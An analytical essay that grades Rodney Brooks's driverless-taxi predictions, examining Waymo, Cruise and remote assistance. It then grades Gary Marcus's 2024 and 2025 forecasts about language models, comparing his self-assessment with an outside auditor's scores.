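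## 2023 to 2026: robotaxis and the meaning of "driverless"

Brooks lost a point when he tightened his test for the conversational agent, but a similar change spared him what would have been his clearest miss, on robotaxis. These taxis carry paying passengers with no human driver in the car. In 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi service would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points in a major US city before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He didn't mark the prediction wrong, because people in remote offices sometimes help the cars.

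### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was the first company to run a regular driverless taxi service in the center of a major US city. *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part III* (Brooks, 2023) describes almost 40 rides that Brooks took with Cruise, starting in May 2022, all with nobody in the driver's seat. He rode free at first and later paid. He sometimes waited more than 20 minutes, and sometimes the car drove past him and canceled the ride. The pickup point was never his house and could be as far as two blocks away. The cars improved in busy restaurant districts during 2023, and eventually they would stop in a lane of traffic to let him out, much as an Uber driver does.

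On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit the pedestrian, which Brooks thinks a human driver would probably have done too, but it then dragged the person about 20 feet while trying to get off the road. California's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked Cruise's licenses. Cruise grounded its fleet, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November, as Fortune (2023) reported. GM closed Cruise in December 2024, after spending nearly a decade and $10 billion on it.

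Vogt had also confirmed that people were helping the cars remotely 2–4% of the time. According to Gizmodo, the company added that a remote session typically occurred every four to five miles. In late 2023 Brooks wrote that humans had been intervening in almost 5% of rides, but Vogt's figure was a share of time. With a session every four or five miles, far more than 5% of rides must have included one, so Brooks's mistake made Cruise's cars look more independent than they were.

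By January 2024 the authorities had ordered only Cruise's robotaxis off the streets, and Waymo's kept driving. That month the Los Angeles Times suggested that skeptics might feel "ultimately validated" by the order.

### Waymo and its smaller rivals

At the end of 2024 Waymo served parts of San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, and it had provided 4 million rides that year. In 2025 it added Austin and Atlanta, where riders book through Uber. By that November its service around San Francisco covered 260 square miles and reached San Jose. Growth then sped up:

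| Date | US cities or metropolitan areas | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 4 | 1,500 |
| August 2025 | 5 | About 1,800 |
| February 2026 | 6 | 3,000 |
| October 2026 | 15 | 4,000 to 4,500 |

Sources differ slightly on how many cities Waymo serves. *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) put the number at 11 in August. Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened at the start of September, bringing the total to 14 according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026), but 13 according to *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026). The October figures come from *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026), which also reports that Waymo was preparing to open in about a dozen more US cities.

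A city on this list may have few cars. Bloomberg's estimates, which Herger reproduces, are more than 1,200 for San Francisco and more than 900 for Los Angeles, but only dozens each for San Antonio and Denver. Waymo is also growing within the cities it already serves. In late October, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported expansions in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area, all within a week.

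In February 2026 Waymo was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week across the country. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state data showing about 357,000 a week in California alone by September. Brooks reports that Waymo cut back its freeway driving in May 2026 after several safety incidents, and he blames its cars for an hours-long traffic jam in San Francisco on 4 July.

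Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds vehicles with no steering wheel or pedals. At the end of 2025, it offered free rides in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco, but only to people who had applied. In July 2026, Brooks considered it "still not really available to the public".

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, at first with about 30 cars and an employee in the front passenger seat of each. In October Elon Musk said that Austin would have 500 cars by the end of the year. By November he was talking about doubling the fleet, to about 60. In March 2026 Tesla described the service to a US senator as "fully autonomous", but in July Brooks wrote that every car still had a human driver aboard or in a chase car. If so, the service doesn't help decide any of his predictions.

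### What a remote assistant does

A robotaxi may stop and contact an operations center if a double-parked delivery van blocks its lane and the only way past is across a double yellow line. Someone there could watch through the car's cameras and steer it around the van with a joystick, which is remote driving. Or they could tell the car that it may go around and let it carry out the maneuver itself, which is remote assistance.

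The example comes from Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the levels of driving automation at SAE International, an engineering standards body. She told Brooke and Visnic (2021) in an interview that a car that needs the joystick is Level 3, while a car that needs only the instruction is Level 4. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system reaches its limits. At Level 4, the car must handle its own failures, for example by pulling over somewhere safe, even if nobody answers its call.

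Other standards also separate remote assistance from remote driving. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines remote assistance as help that supports "trip continuation", and excludes driving, emergency fallback and "any immediate safety critical interventions". Under the American industry's guidance, remote assistants step in when the system can't handle a situation, according to AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*.

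A Level 4 car has to stay safe without human help, but it can rely on help to finish a trip. In January 2026 Brooks argued that reliance on remote humans "is not what level 4 promises". By SAE's account this is wrong, at least since the committee revised its standard in 2021. Wendling called the distinction one of the "thorniest issues" in that revision, so someone reading Brooks's list in 2018 couldn't easily have settled the matter by looking up Level 4.

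Brooks makes a better argument when he doesn't rely on the levels of automation. He says that in 2018 people expected cars to drive themselves wherever they were told to go "with no further human control inputs". That expectation is about finishing trips, so a Waymo that needs human advice to get past a van doesn't meet it.

Waymo gave its fullest account of its remote help system in February 2026, after Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to seven companies with questions about remote help. When a car meets something ambiguous, it sends a request, and software assigns it to an available agent with the right training. The agent might check whether a passenger has left the car dirty, or suggest a path around an obstacle. Meanwhile the car keeps driving and often resolves the ambiguity itself. It can also reject the agent's advice. Agents don't watch particular cars, and each exchange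 typically lasts seconds.

Waymo told Markey that it has never used remote driving. It has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but at the time of its reply it had used the tool only in training. Tesla told Markey that its operators may take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour, which is remote driving by Wendling's definition.

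The phrase "only advice" can understate the human role. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, describes a case that the National Transportation Safety Board investigated, in which a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Every company had assured Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but this car followed it, so human judgment was affecting safety as well as convenience.

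### The power cut of 20 December 2025

A power cut across San Francisco on Saturday, December 20, 2025, gave the clearest public view of how much Waymo depends on its human helpers. Drivers there must treat an intersection with dark traffic lights as an all-way stop. By nightfall, stationary Waymos were blocking many intersections.

Waymo said three days later that its cars are programmed to follow the rule and had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that they sometimes requested a "confirmation check" from a human first. The outage caused a spike in requests, the human agents fell behind, and some cars waited for responses in already congested streets. Waymo paused the service and directed its cars to park. It said it had introduced the checks out of caution when the fleet was smaller, and would now give the cars information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively.

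Brooks concluded that Waymo "clearly did not have enough humans on duty". The company's mention of a backlog supports this conclusion. He compared the check to a debugging feature that engineers should have made unnecessary before deploying so many cars. He also objected to Waymo's plan to train more police and firefighters to deal with its vehicles, since they would already be busy in an earthquake.

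The explanation also shows that the cars could usually do the task themselves, so humans weren't secretly driving the fleet. In its reply to Markey two months later, Waymo called remote assistance "a helpful safety redundancy" that a car may request even when it could confidently proceed. But that description doesn't fit a car that waits at an intersection until somebody answers. The power cut is good evidence that Waymo's service, as it ran in 2025, needed human help to keep working at scale on a bad day, but it isn't much evidence of how often the cars need that help on a normal day.

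### How often do people help?

Brooks has given two estimates of how often remote inputs occur. In January 2025 he wrote that there were reports of one every one to two miles. A year later he wrote that "it is believed to be every few miles". He didn't name a source for either figure. The closest thing to a source is Cruise's rate of one session every four to five miles, but that figure is from 2023 and a different company.

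Waymo hasn't published how often its cars request remote help. It told Senator Markey that the rate was confidential business information, that requests per mile had fallen materially over time, and that the car resolves the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers. The other six companies didn't disclose their rates either. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported Markey's complaint of "a stunning lack of transparency".

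Waymo (2026) says that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, while its cars drove over four million miles a week. A week has 168 hours, so the agents were on duty for a total of about 11,760 hours a week, and the cars drove roughly 340 miles for each of those hours.

| If a human helped every... | Each agent would help about... | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 miles | 227 times an hour | 16 seconds |
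| 3 miles | 113 times an hour | 32 seconds |
| 4.5 miles (Cruise's rate) | 76 times an hour | 48 seconds |
| 30 miles | 11 times an hour | 5 minutes |

These times assume that agents never pause and are equally busy at all hours. The 70 agents also include a specialist team that handles collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing, which takes much longer than half a minute. An intervention every one to two miles is therefore hard to believe. Every three miles is just about possible if nearly every case takes seconds, but the agents would hardly ever rest.

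On this evidence, Brooks's later estimate of "every few miles" is plausible as a rate of requests but probably too high as a rate of human help. If cars requested help every three miles and resolved nine in ten requests on their own, a human would give advice about every 30 miles, which the staff could manage easily. The nine in ten is an illustration, since "vast majority" isn't a number.

Outsiders have little other evidence. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), a Hacker News discussion of Brooks's post, one commenter had heard from friends that the true figure was more than 100 miles. Another argued that it couldn't be one or two miles, because passengers would notice the car stopping to wait. That argument isn't decisive if, as Waymo says, the car usually keeps driving while it waits.

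Brooks also has to guess when a remote human is guiding a robotaxi. In November 2025, an empty Waymo tried to squeeze past a truck delivering a pallet to him on his steep street. He walked straight at the car to make it back up, and it tried twice more. After a long pause, it turned around and left. He inferred that a remote human had told it where to go, which seems likely, but he couldn't confirm this from the street.

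### The first three robotaxi predictions

Brooks predicted that the first driverless taxi service in a major US city, with dedicated pick-up points and restrictions on weather and time of day, would come no earlier than 2022. His later scorecards give the date as 2021. In January 2024 he insisted that this hadn't happened even in 2023, because humans had been helping Cruise's cars. "THIS IS NOT DRIVERLESS", he wrote, and he assumed the same of Waymo until it said otherwise.

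He didn't need that argument, because a service that began in San Francisco in 2022 or 2023 is compatible with either date. The only serious evidence against the prediction is that Waymo had opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in October 2020, but those were in the suburbs, and most people wouldn't call that a service in a major city.

The next prediction was that such services would reach ten major cities no earlier than 2025, using cars that people also drove at other times. It is correct by any reasonable standard. Waymo was in three cities when 2025 began, and Cruise had started in six before it shut down, so together they had reached at most nine. Waymo passed ten in 2026, but with dedicated taxis. Brooks had imagined owners sending their own cars out to work as taxis, which he now thinks is unlikely before 2050. He says he "got suckered" by Musk's hype about it.

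Brooks predicted that 50 of the 100 biggest US cities would have driverless taxis no earlier than 2028. He marked this correct in July 2026, about 18 months before 2028. He wrote that he had originally meant "really driverless", but would now accept services like Waymo's "since the world has changed out from under me". He still excluded any service with a safety driver in a front seat.

He reasoned that Waymo would double from five cities to ten during 2026 and would then have to quintuple in 2027. But by October Waymo had already tripled to 15 areas, so it needs to grow a little more than threefold to reach 50, and it is preparing about a dozen more. One of its new cities is Denver, although Brooks had noted in January that Waymo had made no promises about places with heavy snow. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relays a report by the news site Semafor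 that the company wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later, which would be enough for 400 in each of 50 cities.

The total also depends on how cities are counted. Brooks's prediction is about cities, while most of the published totals are for metropolitan areas. San Francisco and San Jose are both among the 100 biggest cities, but Waymo serves them as one area, so a grader who counted them separately would get a total higher than 15. Brooks will probably still be right, because reaching 50 cities by the end of 2027 would require even faster expansion than in 2026. But the prediction has a year left to run, and the margin is thinner than it looked to him in July.

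### The 2032 prediction and "hemming and hawing"

The prediction about arbitrary pick-up and drop-off is the one readers disagree on. Brooks wrote beside it in 2018, "This is what Uber, Lyft, and conventional taxi services can do today." In January 2024 he commented that it had "looked like it was getting close until the dirty laundry came out", referring to the disclosures about Cruise.

A year later he put Waymo's San Francisco service under "hemming and hawing", his new category for early arrivals where "the underlying achievement is not what everyone expected". Usually this is because a company promised a machine that works alone and delivered one that relies on people. An entry in this category is neither a hit nor a miss, but his July 2026 tally of open predictions seems to leave this one out, so he apparently considers it closed.

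Brooks's other example of the category is the flying car. Companies now use the term for electric helicopters that carry people between fixed landing sites and can't drive on roads. Brooks refuses to count these, which is fair because they don't meet the definition of a flying car he published in 2018, but he published no definition of "driverless" that year.

Several commenters on Hacker News accused Brooks of changing the test. "Don't like that Waymo broke your prediction? Fine just move your goalposts," one wrote. Another called his criticisms of Waymo "absurd to the point of dishonesty". A more careful objection was that Waymo might never be able to pass the new test. If Waymo announced that humans stepped in only once every 1,000 miles, Brooks could multiply that rate by all the miles Americans drive, get billions of interventions, and say the cars still weren't driving themselves. One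 defender replied that if humans are operating the cars, "they simply are not self driving".

That reply depends on what "operating" means. Brooks's 2019 definition also ruled out remote operation, so critics should credit him with raising the issue well before the dispute. But operating a car remotely most naturally means driving it remotely, which Waymo doesn't do. Brooks's comment about Cruise's dirty laundry suggests that, until late 2023, he was judging the cars by what a passenger could see. He may have been reacting to new facts rather than trying to improve his grade. Even so, the facts changed his grade only because he added a condition that the 2018 prediction didn't contain.

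Human drivers get remote help as well. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, another reply to Markey, Interiano (2026) compares the advisers who help Aurora's self-driving trucks with the dispatchers who have long advised human truckers. A trucker is still driving when a dispatcher tells her about a closed road, but she wouldn't be considered competent if she had to call in every three miles. So the frequency of help matters, and the companies won't release it. Without that data, nobody can apply a test that allows a little remote help, though a test that allows none would still be clear.

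Brooks's strongest reason for caring about the remote helpers is economic. A driverless taxi was attractive because it would save the cost of a driver, and every remote worker reduces that saving. The reduction is small, however. Cruise employed one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*, and Waymo's February 2026 figures work out to about 43 cars per agent on duty. Many cars are parked at any given time, so comparing hours of work is fairer. One hour of an agent's work supports 340 miles of driving, which a taxi driver averaging 20 miles per hour would need 17 hours to cover. One commenter compared this with factories, where automation took over without eliminating the operator, because one operator could run eight machines.

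Waymo has other labor costs. Staff clean and charge the cars, and gig workers earn around $20 for jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger has left open, which a human driver would do at no extra charge. Hubbard found that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their miles in California without a passenger. It isn't clear that the company makes money, and Brooks wrote in 2018 that his milestones were about sustainable businesses. He could have used that condition to argue that the prediction is still unresolved. That would have been a fairer defense than citing remote assistance, because he had published the condition in advance, but he didn't base his grade on it.

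His one other reason was that Waymo is less flexible than a human driver about where it stops. In two dozen rides in 2025, it chose the pick-up point and rarely left him right at his house. In 2024 it sometimes stopped half a block away in the rain. This objection comes from the original wording, since he wrote "arbitrary" and named Uber as the standard. But he used "arbitrary" to distinguish this service from the earlier, limited one, whose passengers would have to use marked stops like those for buses. A taxi that will take someone to within half a block of almost any address in its area is much closer to Uber than to a bus.

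The fairest grade for this prediction is a miss. Waymo carried paying passengers around San Francisco with nobody in the car, to places they chose, about eight years before Brooks thought that anyone could. Here is how all four predictions come out if "driverless" means only that no human is in the car, and if it also rules out remote help:

| Prediction | No human in the car | No remote help either |
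|---|---|---|
| First limited service in a major city, NET 2022 (2021 in later scorecards) | Correct, unless the Phoenix suburbs count | Correct |
| Ten major cities, NET 2025 | Correct | Correct |
| 50 of the 100 biggest cities, NET 2028 | Open, probably correct | Open, almost certainly correct |
| Arbitrary pick-up and drop-off in one city, NET 2032 | Wrong | Open, on course to be correct |

The choice of definition changes the result only for the 2032 prediction, and Brooks used the strict definition there. He used the loose one for the 50-city prediction. He deserves some credit for that, because the loose definition makes the prediction easier to disprove, and he said openly that he was relaxing the test. But he was also confident that no company would reach 50 cities in time, so he gave up nothing by relaxing it. If the meaning of "driverless" has changed enough for Waymo's cars to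 count toward the 50 cities, they should also count in San Francisco.

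## 2024: Marcus's seven predictions, graded 7 and 3.25 out of 7

Marcus's predictions about language models led to the same kind of argument over definitions as Brooks's predictions about robotaxis. In December 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, Marcus's *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-4* made seven "dark predictions" about it. GPT-4 would make stupid errors that nobody could fully predict, reason unreliably, and often hallucinate, or produce fluent but false statements, as when ChatGPT told a user that churros were good for surgery because of their compact size. Other programs couldn't rely on its output, it wouldn't be AGI, nobody would have solved how to align it with human values, and LLMs would be only part of any eventual AGI. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, Marcus's *GPT-4’s successes, and GPT-4’s failures* called it "legitimately amazing" but still unreliable. At the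 end of 2024 he judged that the seven predictions had "largely held true" for every model released that year, with only the one about eventual AGI pending. He was probably right about most of them, but they were hard to get wrong. A reader of his newsletter complained that the wording of one made it "almost impossible to be wrong", and that "common" hallucinations had no definition.

### Seven predictions in one tweet

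On 10 March 2024, with ten weeks of the year already gone, Marcus tweeted seven more predictions, most of them only a few words long. One was that nobody would have much of a "moat", a lasting advantage that protects a company from competitors. The table gives his grades and those of the reader whom he asked for a critique:

| Prediction for 2024 | Marcus | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 GPT-4-level models | Right | 0.35 |
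| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing GPT-5) | Right, with a possible asterisk | 0 |
| Price wars | Right | 1 |
| Very little moat for anyone | Right | 0.8 |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | Right | 1 |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | Right | 0 |
| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | Right | 0.1 |
| Total | 7 | 3.25 |

The asterisk was for o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024 but had not yet released or opened to broad scrutiny. Apart from o3, Marcus saw many models at GPT-4's level with only incremental improvements, and nothing that OpenAI thought worthy of the name GPT-5. He wrote that companies had adopted AI far less than most people expected. He also called total profits, excluding those of hardware companies such as Nvidia, "modest at best". Most of the companies involved had lost money.

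In the same post he admitted several mistakes not on this list. He wrote that he was "flat out wrong about investors", having doubted that OpenAI would get another big funding round before it raised money at a valuation of more than $150 billion. He called his prediction that 2024 would be the year of AI disillusionment "overstated", though he thought it might deserve partial credit. AI-generated misinformation had spread, as he had warned, but had done less harm than he feared. He had also suggested that people might someday see OpenAI as the WeWork of AI, after the office-rental company whose valuation collapsed, but events had not confirmed this.

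None of these mistakes lowers the score of 7 out of 7, because none of them was in the tweet. The tweet was a natural choice for the "core set" of his predictions, since it was his own summary, but he chose it after he knew the results. A perfect score on it would therefore overstate his record even if every grade were fair.

### Grading by turning each prediction around

The auditor wrote out the opposite of each prediction and asked which version described 2024 better. The opposite of "price wars", for instance, is that AI companies don't often have to cut prices to stay competitive. Writing out the opposite is useful because the grader has to work out what would have counted as failure, which a four-word prediction doesn't specify.

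But the result depends on how the grader words the opposite. For "modest lasting corporate adoption", he wrote that adoption would be either close to zero or among the fastest of any technology in American history. Adoption that was quick but not record-breaking fits neither version. For the moat, his opposite was that a leading company could make large amounts of money without worrying much about competition. Hardly any industry works like that, so this wording made Marcus's prediction easier to satisfy.

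The auditor thought 4 out of 7 would also be reasonable, but that 5 would be "seriously stretching things". A blogger who writes as lhl graded four of the predictions, giving 1 for the number of models, 0 for no massive advance, and half a point each for price wars and moats. Those grades total 2, close to the auditor's 2.15 for the same four, but the two graders gave the same mark only for no massive advance.

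They differed on prices because they expected different things from a price war. The auditor thought companies were competing hard on price, though less than he had expected, and found the prediction too vague to judge properly. By lhl's figures, the price per million tokens (the word fragments that LLMs read and write) fell 88%, from $37.50 for GPT-4 at launch to $4.40 for its successor GPT-4o by late 2024. But the most advanced models still cost about as much as in 2023, and lhl thought prices had fallen too steadily for a true war. One commenter on the audit called the prediction false because a ChatGPT subscription still cost $20 a month. The auditor answered that $20 now bought something wildly different. He seems right, and a full point for price wars is fair.

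On moats, lhl took off a fifth of a point because the same few companies had stayed in the race for years, which suggests that something was protecting them. He thought it was capital, distribution and huge amounts of computing power. The prediction about hallucinations was the only one nobody disputed.

### How many models reached GPT-4's level?

The auditor used a list from Epoch AI, a research group, of models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, roughly the scale of GPT-4. He named 20 such models for 2024, from 11 companies. He expected the true number to be higher, because Epoch had 22 more borderline cases and developers had learned to get better results from the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports a similar pace, about two new models a month during 2024.

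Some of the 20 models are doubtful. Epoch thinks o1-mini was probably too small to qualify, and o3 wasn't yet available to the public. The threshold is also about half of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 itself, 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Eight of the 20 models have estimates at least that high, and three more (o1, o3 and Gemini 2.0 Pro) have no published figure. This stricter threshold would give a count of 8 to 11 models, mostly within Marcus's range.

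That count isn't a good reason to grade the prediction correct, though. Marcus wrote about the level of the models, which most naturally means what they can do, and newer models could match GPT-4 with less computing power. Epoch also inferred many of its figures from test scores, using a method that is off by a factor of about two on average. Counting companies instead of models doesn't support the prediction either. lhl lists ten companies with a model as good as GPT-4, including OpenAI, but the auditor's list contains five others.

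Marcus replied that there had been about two such models when he wrote, and that people were surprised to hear they would become widespread. Epoch AI also found only a few models at that scale at the end of March 2024. A commenter who sympathized with both men explained that they had been talking to different people. Many in the auditor's circle expected dozens of GPT-4-level models by mid-2023, because they had looked at how many chips Nvidia planned to make. Marcus's guess was lower than theirs, though it was high for his own circle. The commenter pointed out that "7 or more" would have been right, but Marcus also set an upper limit, which the industry exceeded.

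### GPT-5 and the "massive advance"

Marcus objected most strongly to getting no credit for his prediction about GPT-5. He wrote that "practically everybody" had thought its release was imminent, that he had taken a risk by disagreeing, and that he had explicitly named GPT-5 as a yardstick. OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 in 2024, so by that yardstick he was right.

The auditor gave a 0 because reasoning models had arrived. These are LLMs, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, trained further to work through a problem in steps before answering. He considered them the biggest advance since roughly the transformer. He counted o3 even though it was still unreleased, because the prediction was about advances in AI, not products on sale. Test scores support his view. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, lhl reports 67.2 for o1-mini, more than double GPT-4's 32.5.

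Several commenters took Marcus's side. One remembered 2024 as a year of growing doubt about LLMs, in which the magic of scaling "really seemed to slow". Another argued that a better base model improves everything people build on it, while reasoning training does not. This commenter suspected that OpenAI had released reasoning models to distract investors from its failure to produce a good new base model, and predicted that reasoning models wouldn't matter much in the long run. Language models' later results in mathematics count against that prediction.

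Other commenters focused on the prediction's wording. Its main claim is "no massive advance", and GPT-5 appears only in brackets. Marcus was right if the brackets define the claim, but if GPT-5 is only an example, another massive advance could prove him wrong, and arguably one did. One commenter thought half credit would be reasonable and found it odd to let the grade depend on OpenAI's branding, since the company could have made the prediction false by calling one of its reasoning models GPT-5.

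The name "GPT-5" turned out to be a poor guide to progress. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, disappointed many people, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Commenters on the audit disagreed about whether OpenAI had originally meant GPT-4.5 to be GPT-5. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Marcus reported that the company's odds of having the best model at the end of the month fell from 75% to 14% within an hour on the betting site Polymarket.

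The auditor questioned whether Marcus was going against the crowd, doubting that anyone in late 2023 had expected GPT-5 within a few months. A commenter checked old prediction markets and found that in the last three months of 2023, traders gave GPT-5 only a 2–7% chance of arriving that year. But in January 2024, traders in one market put the chance of its arriving before January 2025 at 76%. So "imminent" was an exaggeration, but Marcus did disagree with traders, who thought GPT-5 would probably arrive within the year.

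Forecasters moved toward Marcus's view only later. In May 2024 their median estimate for the release was December, which made the odds of a release that year roughly even. Around September, traders on *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model expected to be called* gave it a 23% chance.

Two things reduce the credit he deserves. First, his yardstick also allowed for a "disappointing GPT-5", so not all of the 76% counted against him. If traders had thought that GPT-5, once released, had a one-in-three chance of disappointing people, they would have given his yardstick roughly even odds, with 24% for no release and about 25% for a disappointing one. Second, the timing of earlier releases favored him. GPT-4 came almost three years after GPT-3, and the same gap would have put GPT-5 at the end of 2025. The auditor made this point himself when he called the end of 2024 an aggressive date.

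Half a point seems fair for this prediction. Marcus was right about GPT-5 when most traders disagreed with him, but he was wrong to predict "no massive advance", because reasoning models were one.

### Adoption and profits

The auditor was most dismissive of the prediction of "modest lasting corporate adoption". He wrote that every corporation was trying to put AI into its products, and that he couldn't imagine how adoption could be faster. Marcus replied that many companies had tried AI, but "proofs of concept are not adoption", and that many articles and surveys described companies that weren't getting the returns they had expected. Some commenters agreed with Marcus that trying to adopt AI was different from adopting it successfully.

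Another commenter cited surveys that found rapid growth. A survey by the consultancy Bain found that the average number of AI uses companies had in production doubled between October 2023 and December 2024. In a US Census Bureau survey, the share of firms using AI grew at an annual rate of 78%. Bain's figure weakens Marcus's argument because it counts systems in production, not trials. But a growth rate doesn't show whether adoption was modest. If 5% of firms use AI, 78% growth raises the share to only about 9%.

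The phrase also has two possible meanings. The auditor first read it as predicting that adoption would be modest and would last. He later accepted that Marcus might have meant a modest amount of lasting adoption, perhaps alongside a lot of short-lived experimenting. He still thought the case for this reading was weak, but agreed that nobody could settle it at the end of one year. A commenter suggested looking for companies that try a system in one warehouse, expand it to most of the building and then start on a second. This test is sensible, but nobody in the discussion had the data to apply it.

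Marcus's prediction was substantive under either meaning, because a scholar writing for Stanford's institute for human-centered AI had forecast "mass adoption by companies" in 2024. But without an agreed meaning or a figure for what counts as modest, this item is best left ungraded.

On profits, the auditor counted the whole industry, including Nvidia, which he said was making more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on operations. Marcus accused him of "inventing your own definition", and even a commenter who rejected Marcus's other complaints agreed that Marcus obviously hadn't meant "the people selling the shovels". Marcus's reading is the better one, because the rest of the tweet is about companies that make models. But he could have avoided the argument by explicitly excluding chipmakers in March, as he did in his prediction about profits for 2025.

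But the second half of the prediction was that 7 to 10 companies would share the profits, and Marcus's own review found that most of the companies had lost money. He was roughly right that profits would be small but probably wrong about how many companies would share them, so half a point is fairer than either 0.1 or 1.

Marcus gets 4.15 out of 6, or 69%, if the predictions about GPT-5 and profits each earn half a point, the adoption prediction is left out, and the auditor's other marks stay the same. The auditor's score was 46%, and Marcus's own was 100%.

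### Disputes about facts and disputes about wording

Only a few of these disagreements were about facts. People disagreed about how much companies were using AI in production, and whether reasoning training gives a model new abilities or only brings out those it already has. They also didn't know how good o3 was in December 2024. OpenAI had published its scores, but one commenter believed the o3 released in 2025 was a different model, in which case later experience with it couldn't settle the question. Resolving these disagreements takes better data or time, not more careful wording.

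Most of the gap between 7 and 3.25 came from how the predictions were worded. A single sentence with a number or a name could have settled each of those disputes. The sentences below are examples, and Marcus would have had to choose his own figures. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

| Prediction | What the graders disputed | A sentence that would have settled it |
|---|---|---|
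| 7 to 10 GPT-4-level models | What "level" means, and whether to count models or companies | By 31 December 2024, 7 to 10 companies will have released a model that matches GPT-4's launch score on MMLU. |
| No massive advance | Whether GPT-5 was the test or an example | OpenAI will not release a model named GPT-5 in 2024. |
| Price wars | How fast prices must fall | By the end of 2024, a model that matches GPT-4 on MMLU will cost less than a quarter of GPT-4's launch price. |
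| Very little moat | How close competitors must be | At the end of 2024, at least five companies will have a model within five points of the best MMLU score. |
| Modest lasting adoption | What "modest" and "lasting" mean | In its last survey of 2024, the Census Bureau will find that fewer than 10% of US firms use AI. |
| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | Whether Nvidia counts | Seven to ten companies, not counting chipmakers, will make a profit on AI models in 2024, and together they will make less than $1 billion. |

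People who write prediction market questions already work this way. *Will GPT-5 be released before Oct 2025?* counts a model as released only if any paying customer can use it in at least four of nine listed countries. To handle the branding problem, the market that gave 23% in September counts a model with another name only if OpenAI makes clear that it is the one everybody had expected to be called GPT-5.

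A commenter suggested that Marcus use a more elaborate prediction about GPT-5, which was that scaling up the initial training would not produce a model released in 2024 that improved on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The commenter thought this would have been fairly clearly correct, but that few people in their circle would have disagreed with it. The short sentence in the table would have been a better prediction for Marcus, because it was plainly true at the end of the year and a market had put its probability at only 24% in January.

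Marcus rejected the criticism of his wording. He called the audit "incredibly uncharitable" and said that anyone could nitpick almost any set of predictions in the same way. He may be right, but he had called all seven correct without saying what would have made any of them wrong. He offered to respond to a balanced study of his predictions going back to a 1998 article. In 2026, other people used AI models to grade thousands of his claims. The commenter who had sympathized with both men suggested that Marcus and somebody from the auditor's circle write predictions for mid-2026 together and remove the ambiguities before the results were in.

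## 2025: Marcus's 25 predictions in three confidence levels

Marcus wrote his 2025 list more carefully than the tweet. Many of the 25 entries run to a full sentence or two, often with an example of what he meant. He also sorted them by confidence: 17 high, six medium, and two low "but worth discussing". He gave no probabilities. He published the list in the same post in which he gave himself 7 out of 7 for 2024, before he had seen the audit's complaints about his wording.

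The 17 high-confidence predictions can be grouped by what each one depends on:

| What the prediction depends on | High-confidence predictions |
|---|---|
| An existing condition continuing | Little US regulation of generative AI; AI safety institutes with little legal authority; copyright lawsuits; rising power use and little transparency about it; OpenAI previewing products long before they are widely available; driverless cars in a modest number of cities; less than 10% of the workforce replaced |
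| A more optimistic forecaster being wrong | No AGI (against Elon Musk); few if any radiologists replaced (against the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton); no system solving more than four of the ten tasks in Marcus's bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage |
| The meaning of a loose word | "Modest or nonexistent" profits from AI models; unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors that "haunt" generative AI; agents "far from reliable"; no humanoid robot "remotely as capable" as Rosie from *The Jetsons*; three short predictions about OpenAI's o3 |

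Marcus graded the list in December 2025. *6-7 AI Predictions from subject matter expert Gary Marcus* (2025), a post on a legal technology blog, discussed his grades on 22 December. By his count, Marcus got 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions right, but he didn't say which one he got wrong. He gave no count for the medium and low groups, though he commented briefly on a few of their entries.

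### Conditions that continued

The copyright lawsuits continued, as Marcus predicted. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one brought by authors, and the New York Times was still suing OpenAI at the end of the year. Courts take years to decide such cases, so this prediction could have failed only if dozens of plaintiffs had settled or dropped their cases within twelve months.

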